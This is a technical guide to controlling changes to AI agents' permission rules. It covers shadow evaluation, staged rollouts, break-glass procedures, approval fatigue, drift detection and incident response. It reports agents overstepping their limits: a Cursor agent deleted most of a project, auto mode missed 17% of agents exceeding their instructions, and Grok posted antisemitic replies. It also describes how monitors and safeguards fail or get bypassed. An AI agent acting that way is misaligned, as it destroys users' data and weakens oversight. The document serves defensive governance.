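In shadow evaluation, the system records what the new rules would decide about each live request but keeps enforcing the old rules. Google describes a similar method for software, called traffic teeing, which copies live requests to a second version of the program and discards its responses. With agent rules, the system only has to compute a second decision, so it doesn't repeat actions such as paying a refund.

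AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to trial a single policy in AgentCore. The engine evaluates the trial policy alongside the active ones, but only the active ones affect the agent. AWS also counts "decision flips", requests whose outcome the trial policy would have changed. For filter thresholds, AWS suggests collecting days or weeks of scores and checking samples from the high, middle and low ranges before choosing a cut-off.

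Suppose the support company runs its $300 limit in shadow for 14 days and records 840 refunds that the new rule would have released without approval. Because the old rule is still in force, a reviewer has checked every one of them, so the company can replace the assumed 5% rejection rate in its cost estimate with a measured one. A 1% canary over the same period would release about eight refunds without approval, which is too few to estimate the loss, and the company would pay out any bad ones among them.

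The shadow record would also reveal a wrong value. If someone had typed $3,000 instead of $300, it would show nearly 100 flips a day instead of 60.

AWS's version has some details that can mislead an administrator:

- In AWS's sample output, a trial policy has an enforcement mode of LOG_ONLY and a status of ACTIVE. Someone who reads only the status could think that the policy is protecting the agents.
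- An active prohibition overrides any permission. If the change weakens an existing prohibition, adding a trial permission beside it will show no flips, because the old prohibition still refuses the requests. The company can instead replay logged requests against complete copies of the old and new policies.
- AWS evaluates each trial policy separately from the other trial policies. If a change needs two new policies to work together, the flip count won't show their combined effect.
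- Moving a single active policy into LOG_ONLY to "test" it is a loosening change, just as it is for the whole engine.

AWS says a sustained count of zero flips means the new policy won't block current traffic. But a rule that misspells the name of the tool it prohibits would also produce zero flips, because it matches nothing. Before relying on the count, the company should therefore send a test request that the new policy is meant to block and check that it produces a flip.

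Shadow evaluation can't show how agents or customers would react to a rule change. A real block might lead an agent to try another route, and a higher refund limit might attract customers who have learned that refunds of $290 go through unchecked. The company still needs a canary to observe these reactions.

### How fast each change should go

Tightening a rule can move through short stages because overly strict rules soon cause complaints, but loosening one needs long stages because overly loose rules can go unnoticed for weeks. Delaying a loosening also does less harm, since customers only get their money later, whereas delaying a tightening leaves a known gap open.

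Delay also does less harm when the company is loosening a rule. If the $300 limit arrives three weeks late, some customers wait longer for their money, but the same delay to a rule that closes a known gap gives attackers three more weeks to use the gap.

This is a good argument for releasing urgent protection everywhere at once, but Cloudflare and CrowdStrike used it too, and both suffered major outages. The bot-detection file that Prince identified as the trigger of Cloudflare's November 2025 outage was a protective update. A company can estimate whether even a short canary is worth the delay. Let *f* be the loss per hour while the gap remains open, *t* the length of the canary in hours, *p* the chance that the change has a fault the canary would catch, and *D* the cost of the outage such a fault would cause. The canary is worthwhile if

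*f* × *t* < *p* × *D*.

Suppose fraudsters are taking $3,000 an hour, so a five-minute canary costs about $250. At the support company, a fault that stops all the agents for an hour costs about $417, so the canary is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is above 60%. The company should tighten the rule everywhere immediately. At a software company where 300 coding agents each do work worth $50 an hour, the same outage costs $15,000, and the canary is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 1.7%. The figures are invented, but they show that the decision depends on the cost of an outage as well as on the threat.

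The company can make urgent changes less risky by preparing them. For example, a switch that holds all refunds for approval is easier to test in advance than a new rule written in an emergency. Staff should practise using the switch on every type of rule it covers. After using it in an emergency, they can write a narrower rule and release it in normal stages.

| Step | Loosening | Routine tightening | Urgent tightening |
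|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluation | Two weeks | One week | None |
| First stage | 1% of agents for three days | 1% for one hour | One test agent, then 1% for five minutes if an outage would be costly |
| Later stages | 10% for a day, then 50% for a day | 10% for four hours | All agents |
| If a signal crosses its limit | Automatic reversal | Automatic reversal, unless the only change is more blocks | Alert to the manager on duty, who decides |

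With the loosening schedule, about 38 refunds go out under the $300 limit in the first five days, compared with 300 refunds if the company releases the limit to everyone at once. The whole schedule takes 19 days, so a manager who wants the higher limit for the holiday season has to request it about three weeks early. The release system should use the faster schedules for a change only if its comparison of effective policies shows that the change tightens rules and loosens none.

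Automatic reversal suits changes that loosen a rule because it restores the stricter version, but reversing a change that tightens a rule reopens the gap it closed. A new rule that blocks fraudulent refunds will increase the number of refused requests, and a system that counts refusals as errors might remove the rule even though it is working. An attacker could also try to cause errors to trigger the reversal. When a tightening change is urgently needed, a person should therefore decide whether the extra errors are worse than reopening the gap.

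### When a product can't target a group

Some products don't let an administrator give new rules to only 1% of agents. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether Claude Code's console can target groups, so an administrator should first test group targeting with a harmless setting.

Where the console can't target a group, Anthropic suggests giving that group a different managed settings file or device-management profile. A company can also run its own gateway, which delivers settings according to the groups in the company's login system. If the console also has settings, the canary group's file needs "merge" mode, which lets the file add deny rules but not remove any that the console still contains. The company can therefore use this method to test a stricter rule, but not the deletion of an old prohibition.

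OpenAI lets administrators assign Codex's cloud rules to groups, which makes it easy to create a canary group. Codex applies only the first matching group's rules, so the canary group needs a complete copy of the existing rules with one value changed.

GitHub (2026) introduced separate Copilot settings files for teams. An administrator marks a setting as overridable and then assigns a file with the new value to the canary team. If someone belongs to several teams, Copilot uses the least restrictive value for each of these settings, so a canary member who is also in a team with looser rules won't receive the stricter value. Teams can add plugins to the company's list but not remove them, so this method can't test removing a plugin. When the rollout ends, the administrator should remove the overridable mark, or other teams' files can still replace the company's value.

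In AgentCore, AWS applies a policy change within a few seconds. To run a canary release there, a company could send 1% of its agents through a second gateway with a separate policy engine.

Delays in delivering new rules also shorten a canary. The support company's agents might check for new rules once an hour at random times, as Claude Code does with console settings. If the canary started when the administrator pressed "save", its agents would then take only about 42 actions under the new rules in the first hour, instead of 83.

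If none of these workarounds is possible, the change reaches everyone at once, and the company can only compare the fleet before and after. It should release the change when staff are available to watch, and immediately run planted tests in every type of session, because their results don't depend on the day of the week.

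## Handling emergencies and pressure to switch rules off

Raising the refund limit in stages takes the support company 19 days. A manager with hundreds of angry customers on a Friday afternoon won't want to wait that long and may ask someone to switch the approval rule off. People will probably find an unsafe way to grant that request if the company has no safe way to grant part of it.

### Why people disable safeguards

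Safeguards sometimes block emergency repairs. In both of its late-2025 outages, Cloudflare found that its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed to fix the problem. Some of those tools also depended on services that had failed.

Deadlines make people less careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that time pressure affected how closely practitioners checked an agent's work, as did trust, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action.

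False alarms make a safeguard look useless. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose new software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts.

Too many approval requests can have the same effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide.

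### The sites that bypassed Cloudflare

When Cloudflare failed on 18 November 2025, many of its customers lost both their websites and the firewall that protected them. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that some restored their sites by routing visitors around Cloudflare, which left the sites without its filtering. Many others couldn't do this because they couldn't reach Cloudflare's control panel or because Cloudflare hosted the DNS records they needed to change.

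Aaron Turner, a security adviser at IANS Research, told Krebs that several high-profile sites chose to bypass Cloudflare during "about an eight hour window". This is one person's estimate, and it is longer than the outage, since all of Cloudflare's services were back to normal less than six hours after the first errors. Some sites may have been slow to switch back, but the article gives no count of the sites or measurement of how long each was exposed.

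Turner warned that criminals watching a shop could see from public address records that it had dropped Cloudflare's protection. Some developers might also have left weaknesses in their sites because Cloudflare usually blocked attacks on them. One company that Turner advised had a huge increase in log entries and was still trying to separate attacks from noise. Krebs did not identify any site that attackers had broken into during the bypass.

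The bypass may have been reasonable for some of these sites, but companies without a prepared fallback had to weigh the risk during an outage.

### How often users approve agents' requests

Anthropic has published the most detailed usage data. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

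People also turn off more of the prompts as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Part of the difference may be that people who reach 750 sessions were more trusting from the start. By summer 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts.

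Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. But the higher rate is weak evidence that experienced users are watching for danger. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption would also have come too late to help PocketOS.

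Anthropic tested whether people read permission prompts, since a high approval rate doesn't show this. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which another model checks the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

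The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer working on a live database. Anthropic also used the result to justify making auto mode the default. Even so, if real users were three times as likely as the testers to reject such commands, they would still approve about 59% of them.

An independent survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), found similar habits. In it, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The rate was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its most careful code reviewers also read permission prompts.

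Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more carefully. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

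### Overridden alerts in medicine

Hospitals have studied a similar problem for longer. When a doctor prescribes a drug by computer, the software may warn about an allergy, a high dose or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can often override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

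A high override rate can reflect sound judgement. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a hospital where doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The software caused many false alarms because it ignored details about the patient.

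But inappropriate overrides can hurt people. In an intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues included, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

The reviewed studies covered different hospitals and types of alert, and only five of the 23 looked at harm. Newer research has similar gaps. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated that doctors overrode 79.8% of them. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies assessed the effect on patients.

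Drug alerts are also an imperfect comparison for agent prompts. Doctors usually know why they chose a drug, but a developer may not understand the command they are asked to approve. Drug alerts appear when software detects a possible problem, whereas many agent prompts appear for every action of a certain type, so even a careful person should approve most of them.

### Telling inattention from reasonable requests

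A company needs evidence about the quality of its reviewers' decisions, because the approval rate alone can't show whether they are paying attention.

| What to measure | Result that suggests inattention | Result that suggests reasonable requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted requests that reviewers should refuse | Reviewers approve many | Reviewers refuse nearly all |
| Second review of a random sample of approvals | Many should have been refusals | Few should have been refusals |
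| Approval rate by level of risk | Similar for minor and serious actions | Lower for serious actions |
| Share of bad requests caught during a shift | Falls as requests accumulate | Stays steady |

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, support the last two comparisons. Only one of the 22 reviews of medical alerts they examined defined how to measure alert fatigue. They propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after ruling out other causes, but nobody has validated this measure yet. They also argue that similar override rates for every type of alert would point more strongly to fatigue.

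According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay attention to some questions, although they may reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

At the support company, reviewers approve 95 of every 100 large refunds. Suppose a second reviewer rechecks 200 approved refunds and finds two bad ones, or 1%. At that rate, about one of the 95 approved refunds is bad. If all five rejections were correct, the reviewers are catching about 84% of bad refunds. If the second reviewer finds 20 bad ones instead, the reviewers are catching only about 34%, even though the approval rate is the same.

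### Reducing the pressure beforehand

The most reliable way to reduce approval prompts is to limit what the agent can do, so that it has less to ask about. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but cautions that this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. "Always allow" buttons also reduce prompts, but they cause drift.

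The remaining approval prompts should describe what an action would change. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever code the script contains. A list of the files that would change is easier to judge. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clear whether an action is reversible, and warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired.

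Another option is to have a model check requests first, as Anthropic's auto mode does. In Anthropic's early tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns control to a person. Anthropic says auto mode can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

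A vendor can also change who approves actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and announced that business plans where it was still optional would follow. A company that relies on manual approval should set that mode explicitly in its managed settings.

Asking users to write their own rules may not help. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants' own rules blocked fewer excessive actions than approving each action or using an automated reviewer. A person had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions the agent took.

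The support company could start by letting the payment system release refunds of up to $300 for lost parcels without a reviewer, if the delivery company's records confirm the loss. If this covers 30 of the 100 large refunds a day, reviewers have 30% fewer to check and can concentrate on cases that need judgement. Because this change loosens a rule, it should go through the normal review and rollout before the busy season.

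### Designing break-glass access

Some emergencies will still happen, and a company needs to decide in advance who may loosen a rule and how. A break-glass procedure could have seven parts:

1. **Named triggers.** The company lists the situations that justify emergency access, such as an approval service that has been down for 15 minutes. A long queue shouldn't count while the risk manager on call can still answer the phone. Microsoft similarly tells customers to use emergency accounts only when normal administrator accounts can't be used.
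2. **Narrow scope.** The emergency account offers a few prepared changes, each limited to one rule and one group of agents. It has no general right to edit rules.
3. **A second person.** A colleague approves the change before it takes effect. If nobody answers within ten minutes, one person may act alone, but the change ends after 30 minutes unless a colleague confirms it. In Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, the company recommends storing emergency passwords where it takes more than one person to reach them.
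4. **Automatic expiry.** The end time is part of the rule, and the enforcement point checks it before each action. A calendar reminder isn't enough, because an exception that nobody removes becomes drift. If agents fetch new rules only once an hour and can't check an end time themselves, a four-hour exception can last five.
5. **An independent alert.** Someone who can't use the emergency access learns of every use immediately, through a channel that still works if the main system fails. Microsoft recommends a high-priority alert for any sign-in, password change or role change on these accounts.
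6. **A substitute safeguard.** Another limit applies while the normal rule is off. For refunds, this could be a cap on the total paid out. A coding agent that normally needs approval to delete data could work on a copy.
7. **A review.** On the next working day, someone else checks the reason for the change and the actions agents took under it. After the Cloudflare outage, Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber suggested questions for such a review, quoted by Krebs on Security. They include what people turned off and for how long, who approved it, and whether any "just for now" arrangements remain.

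Staff also need to practise emergency changes. Microsoft recommends testing emergency accounts every quarter. Each test should cover the prepared changes as well as the login, since Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began when staff used a familiar killswitch on a type of rule they had never tried it on. The test should also confirm that the normal rule returns on time.

### Cloudflare's wider emergency access

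Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so a failure of its network can lock out the people who need to repair it. Before its outages, only a handful of staff could use the emergency routes, and those routes reached only some of the tools. Cloudflare has since built backup authorisation for 18 important services. It ran exercises in small teams, then held a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026.

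Cloudflare wanted emergency access to be more widely available. This makes sense for restoring a service, but it conflicts with limiting how many people can loosen a safety rule. If we again assume an invented 2% yearly risk of theft for each account, the chance that at least one emergency account is stolen in a year is about 10% with five accounts and about 64% with 50.

A company can avoid much of this conflict by treating tightening and loosening differently in emergencies, as it usually does. Many people could then have emergency access to read logs, stop an agent or tighten a rule, but only a few could loosen one. Cloudflare's review covered tools for monitoring, debugging and changing live systems. Widening access to monitoring tools is less risky than widening access to tools that make changes, which someone could use to remove a safeguard.

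### A refund backlog on a Friday

Suppose a delivery company loses a van, and by 5 p.m. on Friday the support company has 300 refunds above $200 waiting for approval. Of these, 150 are in the late-parcel queue and for $300 or less. The support managers want to switch the approval rule off until 9 a.m. on Monday.

The risk manager on call instead offers a $300 limit for the late-parcel queue until 9 p.m. that day. During that time, each customer can receive only one refund without review, and the payment system ends the exception once refunds under it total $40,000.

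Assume that the usual 5% of the refunds are bad. The average loss from a bad refund is $500 across all large refunds and $250 for those between $200 and $300.

| | Rule off for the weekend | $300 limit for one queue |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 64 hours | 4 hours |
| Refunds without review | About 567, including 267 new ones | About 155, including 5 new ones |
| Largest single refund without review | No limit | $300 |
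| Expected loss | About $14,000 | About $1,900 |
| How it ends | Someone turns the rule back on | The payment system ends it automatically |

The expected loss also understates the danger of switching the rule off. If fraudsters notice that large refunds no longer need approval, far more than 5% of those refunds could be bad, and without the rule nothing limits the total loss. Under the exception, the company could lose at most $40,000.

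As soon as the exception starts, the release system requests three test refunds on dummy orders. A $250 refund in the late-parcel queue should go through, while a $350 refund there and a $250 refund in another queue should both wait for approval. At 9:05 p.m., the release system tries another $250 refund in the late-parcel queue, which the payment system should now hold.

The exception leaves about 160 refunds for reviewers. If two reviewers work overtime and each checks 20 refunds an hour, they can finish by 9 p.m. At $40 an hour each, the overtime costs $320, which brings the total cost of this option to about $2,300.

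Those reviewers could also clear the whole backlog without an exception in about eight and a half hours, for roughly $670 in overtime. The exception therefore costs about $1,600 more to finish around four hours sooner. Unless those hours matter a great deal to customers, the risk manager should leave the rule unchanged and call in the reviewers.

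## Detecting and responding to drift and unauthorised changes

Reviews, staged releases and emergency procedures control proposed changes. They don't stop an attacker from editing a rule directly or catch a rule that stops working without being edited. A company therefore has to keep comparing the rules in effect for its agents with the rules it approved.

### How drift builds up

Saved approvals can easily loosen a rule without the user noticing. When Google's coding agent Gemini CLI asks for permission, the user can approve the action once, approve it always or reject it, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). "Always" can cover far more than the user intended. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asked Codex to replace a word in one file, and the approval prompt offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the agent can write to.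 Saved approvals should name a file or folder and expire, perhaps after 30 days.

The same paper's catalogue of 290 public reports includes several other kinds of drift:

- One user of Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. An exception limited to the duplicates would have kept the other files protected.
- In 41 reports, a sandbox was too strict for legitimate work or too loose to prevent harm. Some products offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and users who see that offer repeatedly may turn the sandbox off altogether.
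- In 28 reports, the agent lost the user's instructions when the product shortened a long conversation to make room. A rule that someone types at the start of a session can disappear this way while every settings file stays the same.

The researchers collected these reports from bug trackers, forums, social media and similar sources, so the counts don't show how often each problem occurs.

The same settings file can have different effects in different software versions. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, has run commands in a sandbox by default since versions 2026.3.31 and 2026.4.1 if the machine has the necessary software. A settings file that doesn't mention the sandbox can therefore leave an older installation unprotected. Long-running sessions can also miss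 changes to settings. Anthropic says that Claude Code applies a change to where it sends monitoring data only at the next launch, so a session left open for two weeks uses the old destination the whole time.

Copied templates spread old choices between projects. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports that 10.1% of 6,145 agent configuration files on GitHub were exact duplicates of files in unrelated repositories. In 75.5% of the matching pairs, the copies belonged to different organisations. If the original author fixes a mistake, the copies are not updated automatically. Developers had never revised 58% of the files, though many were too new to have needed revision.

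*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found almost no use of OpenClaw's effective security controls in the public configurations it examined. However, published files may be examples and may not resemble private installations.

Existing rules can fail to cover new tools. A ban on the "delete customer" tool doesn't cover a new "merge customers" tool that deletes one of the two records. A tool can also change while keeping the same name. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public agent setups, of which 1,063 configured tool servers. In 24.5% of those, at least one tool server had no fixed version, so two installations from the same file could run different programs. The study measured what the files declared, not what happened when someone used them. Fixing the version makes an update visible as an edit, which the company can review.

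### When the model changes

A new model can change the effect of a prompt or filter even when the company's settings stay the same. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave the same research papers and review instructions to different versions of several models. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share rated acceptable was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6. When Guo told both versions that about 30% of papers are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

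The two versions ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on a set of 57, which suggests that much of the change was in how strict they were. A company that uses a model to score risky requests could have the same problem if it keeps its cut-off at 0.5 and a new version gives most requests a lower score, because the filter would then block fewer of them. Reviewing papers is a different task from blocking harmful requests, so the size of the change may not carry over. The direction can also vary. Opus became stricter over the whole period, but version 4.8 accepted more papers than 4.7.

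Average scores can hide such changes. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 300 prompts with precise instructions 50 times each on successive OpenAI models. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model was reliably worse on 8.3% of the prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol was reliably worse than GPT-5.5 on 13.3% of the prompts and better on 6.7%. Most of this second decline concerned exact formatting and nearly vanished under more lenient scoring. It is therefore not evidence of weaker safety, but it does show that a company needs to compare results case by case.

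*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure for this, the share of test requests whose outcome changes between versions:

*D* = requests with a different outcome ÷ all test requests.

Suppose the support company runs 500 test requests on its old and new models, and 20 outcomes change, so *D* is 4%. The new model holds 14 requests that the old one allowed, and allows six that the old one held. Overall it looks stricter, but someone needs to inspect the six requests it newly allows. *D* misses changes within an outcome, such as when both models answer but only the new one includes a customer's address. Some outcomes will change by chance, so the company should rerun the requests whose outcomes changed.

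The model that monitors other agents can drift too. Anthropic warns that if a code-review prompt tells Claude Opus 5 to "be conservative", the model may take this literally and report fewer problems. A company that upgrades its monitoring model might see fewer alerts and wrongly conclude that its agents have improved.

Vendors sometimes update a model without any action by the customer. OpenAI offers a model name, `chat-latest`, that always refers to a recent ChatGPT model. OpenAI changed the model behind that name again on 7 October, and its *Changelog* (2026) advises customers to use a different model for production. A company that names a specific version avoids these changes until the vendor retires that version.

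*Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that ordinary change control misses a vendor's release because the change happens outside the company. It proposes suspending the affected agent until it passes its tests again. This makes sense for an agent that can delete data. The support company could instead keep the old model running while it tests the new one, and suspend only refunds if the vendor switches models without notice.

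Even a fixed version may behave differently from day to day. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change by the vendor may be the cause, but a single failure could also be chance.

### Grok's old instructions

xAI said a change to the code that supplies Grok's instructions had restored a deprecated set, causing the antisemitic replies that Grok posted on 8 July 2025. Engineers tested individual lines to find the cause and, according to the statement in Engadget, blamed three instructions: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of a post, and to reply like a human. With these instructions, Grok tended to echo extremism in the posts it answered.

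The company said it noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. At least three of the update's 16 hours therefore passed after the company noticed the problem, and better detection would have shortened only the time before that.

Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* repeats the 16-hour figure from the same statement, so it isn't independent confirmation. One piece of outside evidence does fit xAI's account. Willison had noticed that the line about offending people never appeared in Grok's published prompts, as one would expect if other code was adding it.

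A competing explanation is that xAI had just changed Grok's published prompt, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) dates this change to Monday, 7 July, while PolitiFact places it over the preceding holiday weekend. After the antisemitic posts, xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt, The Decoder reports. The removal may have been a precaution, but it suggests that xAI thought the newer line could have contributed. Both changes may have played a part, and the public evidence isn't enough to separate their effects.

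According to xAI, the extra text came from the program that assembled the prompt. If so, comparing the prompt file with an approved copy would not have detected it. A company should record the complete instructions the model receives and compare those with an approved copy. It should also delete retired instructions from its code, since they can become active again if left there. Before each release, it could also test the bot by sending it a few extremist posts.

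### The detection loop

Detection works as a loop that runs all the time:

1. **Record the approved version.** The record includes the effective policy for each type of session, the full system prompt, the monitoring settings, and the versions of the model, the agent program and every tool. It also lists current exceptions and their end times.
2. **Read the effective policy from each agent.** A central console shows which rules the company sent, so the report has to come from the machine where the agent runs.
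3. **Compare the two.** The comparison uses the version each agent should have at that moment, because a staged rollout gives different agents different rules.
4. **Alert.** If an agent is under looser rules than the approved ones, the person on duty hears about it immediately. Stricter rules can usually wait for a daily list, unless they block urgent work.
5. **Repair, then read again.** The alert stays open until the agent reports the right policy and passes its planted tests.

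Claude Code's `claude doctor` command reports one of four results for the console's rules: they loaded, the company has none, the fetch failed, or the program skipped the fetch. It also gives the reason for a failed or skipped fetch and, after a failure, shows whether a saved policy still applies. A monitoring system should keep these results separate. If it records both "the company has none" and "the fetch failed" as "no rules", staff won't know whether to look for a deleted policy or a broken connection.

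A missing report from an agent should also trigger an alert, because the agent may be switched off or running with its monitoring disabled. The company can tell which only if it has a separate list of the agents that should exist, for example from its login system or cloud bills.

The comparison also has to interpret rules the way the product does. Kapner and colleagues first counted certain permissions for the `find` command as dangerous because `find` can run other programs. According to Claude Code's documentation, those permissions don't cover that use, and correcting the error removed 62 findings. A second program the team wrote to check the first had the same error. The opposite error, treating dangerous permissions as safe, would have hidden real gaps, so the company should test its comparison in a separate environment on agents with deliberately loosened rules.

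### Hashes, logs and planted tests

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Any edit to a stored file, even of one character | A file that the program skips, a new model behind the same name, a bad rule that someone approved |
| Audit log | Which account changed a setting, when, and often the old and new values | Changes by a route that writes no entry, and drift that involves no edit |
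| Planted test | A rule that has stopped working, whatever the reason | Rules and session types that nobody tests, and faults that come and go between tests |

A hash check can miss a change if someone can replace both the file and the approved hash used to check it. Madatha describes a tool that stores the hashes in a lockfile, which lists the exact contents of each component, and stamps the lockfile with a secret key. Madatha presents the stamp as a way to detect accidental or automated corruption, not a determined attacker. Keeping the approved hashes on a system that the agents' administrators can't change gives stronger protection.

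The same tool includes a hash of the previous entry in each new log entry, so the chain of hashes no longer matches if someone alters an old entry. The chain can still look valid if an attacker deletes the newest entries or rewrites everything from some point onward. To detect this, another team can regularly save a copy of the latest hash.

Logs also have gaps that depend on the product. According to Anthropic, the script that Claude Code can run after local edits misses changes made through the console, device-management profiles and registry policies. A company therefore also needs the console's audit log and the device-management system's records.

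Planted tests reveal problems that leave no trace in a file or log, such as a change in how a model responds to a prompt. They should run on every agent, because drift often affects only some of them. If 5% of agents have lost a rule and the company tests 20 at random, the chance of including at least one affected agent is only about 64%. The company would need to test 59 agents to raise the chance to 95%. A planted test doesn't show why a rule failed, so the company needs the hashes and logs to find the cause.

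### Testing that alerts reach a person

A monitor can detect and record a lost rule without anyone finding out. The person on the alert list may have changed jobs, a mail filter may be moving alerts to a junk folder, or the messaging service's access key may have expired. The dashboard looks normal in all three cases because the monitor itself is working.

The support company can test the whole alert route once a day, at a random time. The monitoring system reports a made-up loss of the approval rule, labelled as a test, and the person on duty has five minutes to acknowledge the alert by typing a short code from the message. An automatic delivery receipt isn't enough, because it shows only that a device or server accepted the message.

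If nobody confirms, a second system phones another manager. This system should be independent of the first and should check that a test alert arrives every day. Otherwise, if the monitor failed completely, the test alerts would stop too and nobody would notice.

Frequent tests find a broken route sooner. If the route breaks at a random moment, daily tests at a fixed hour find the fault after 12 hours on average, compared with three and a half days for weekly tests. Testing at random times makes the average delay slightly longer but includes nights and weekends, when the on-call list is most likely to be wrong. More than one test a day would probably teach people to confirm alerts without reading them.

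### Responding to a loosened rule

Suppose the support company's approval rule disappears at 11 p.m. on Sunday. The planted tests run only once a day, at 10 p.m. At 8:30 on Monday morning, a reviewer notices that the approval queue is empty and reports it. Staff restore the rule everywhere by 9 a.m.

The manager on duty first stops the losses by using the prepared switch that holds all refunds. Before repairing anything, staff then copy the current rules, the logs, the software versions and the list of open sessions to storage that the affected accounts can't change, because a repair can destroy evidence. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, for instance, replaces its saved copy of the console's rules after each successful fetch. Restoring the rules can therefore erase the bad version from every laptop.

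To restore the last approved rules, the release system reinstalls a specific approved version, because the version before the latest change may also be bad. Staff run the planted tests in every type of session before they release the held refunds. They also restart sessions that read some settings only at launch.

If someone may have used a stolen account to make the change, staff should block the account at the same time as they restore the rules, or the intruder can repeat the edit. Changing the password may leave existing sessions open and access tokens valid, so staff have to cancel those too. They should then check the account's other activity, including any new accounts, saved approvals or scheduled tasks created with it.

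**Find the exposure window.** The window starts when the first agent loses the rule and ends when the last agent has it back. In this case it lasts ten hours, during which about

100 ÷ 24 × 10 ≈ 42

refunds above $200 went out without approval. If the log doesn't show when the rule disappeared, the company should count from the last planted test that passed. That was at 10 p.m., which gives 11 hours and about 46 refunds. The time of the first complaint is a poor starting point because it can be days too late.

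Reviewers re-examine all 42 refunds in the window, since this takes two people only about an hour. At the usual rate of 5%, about two will be bad, with a loss of roughly $1,000. If a thief removed the rule to collect refunds, many more could be bad.

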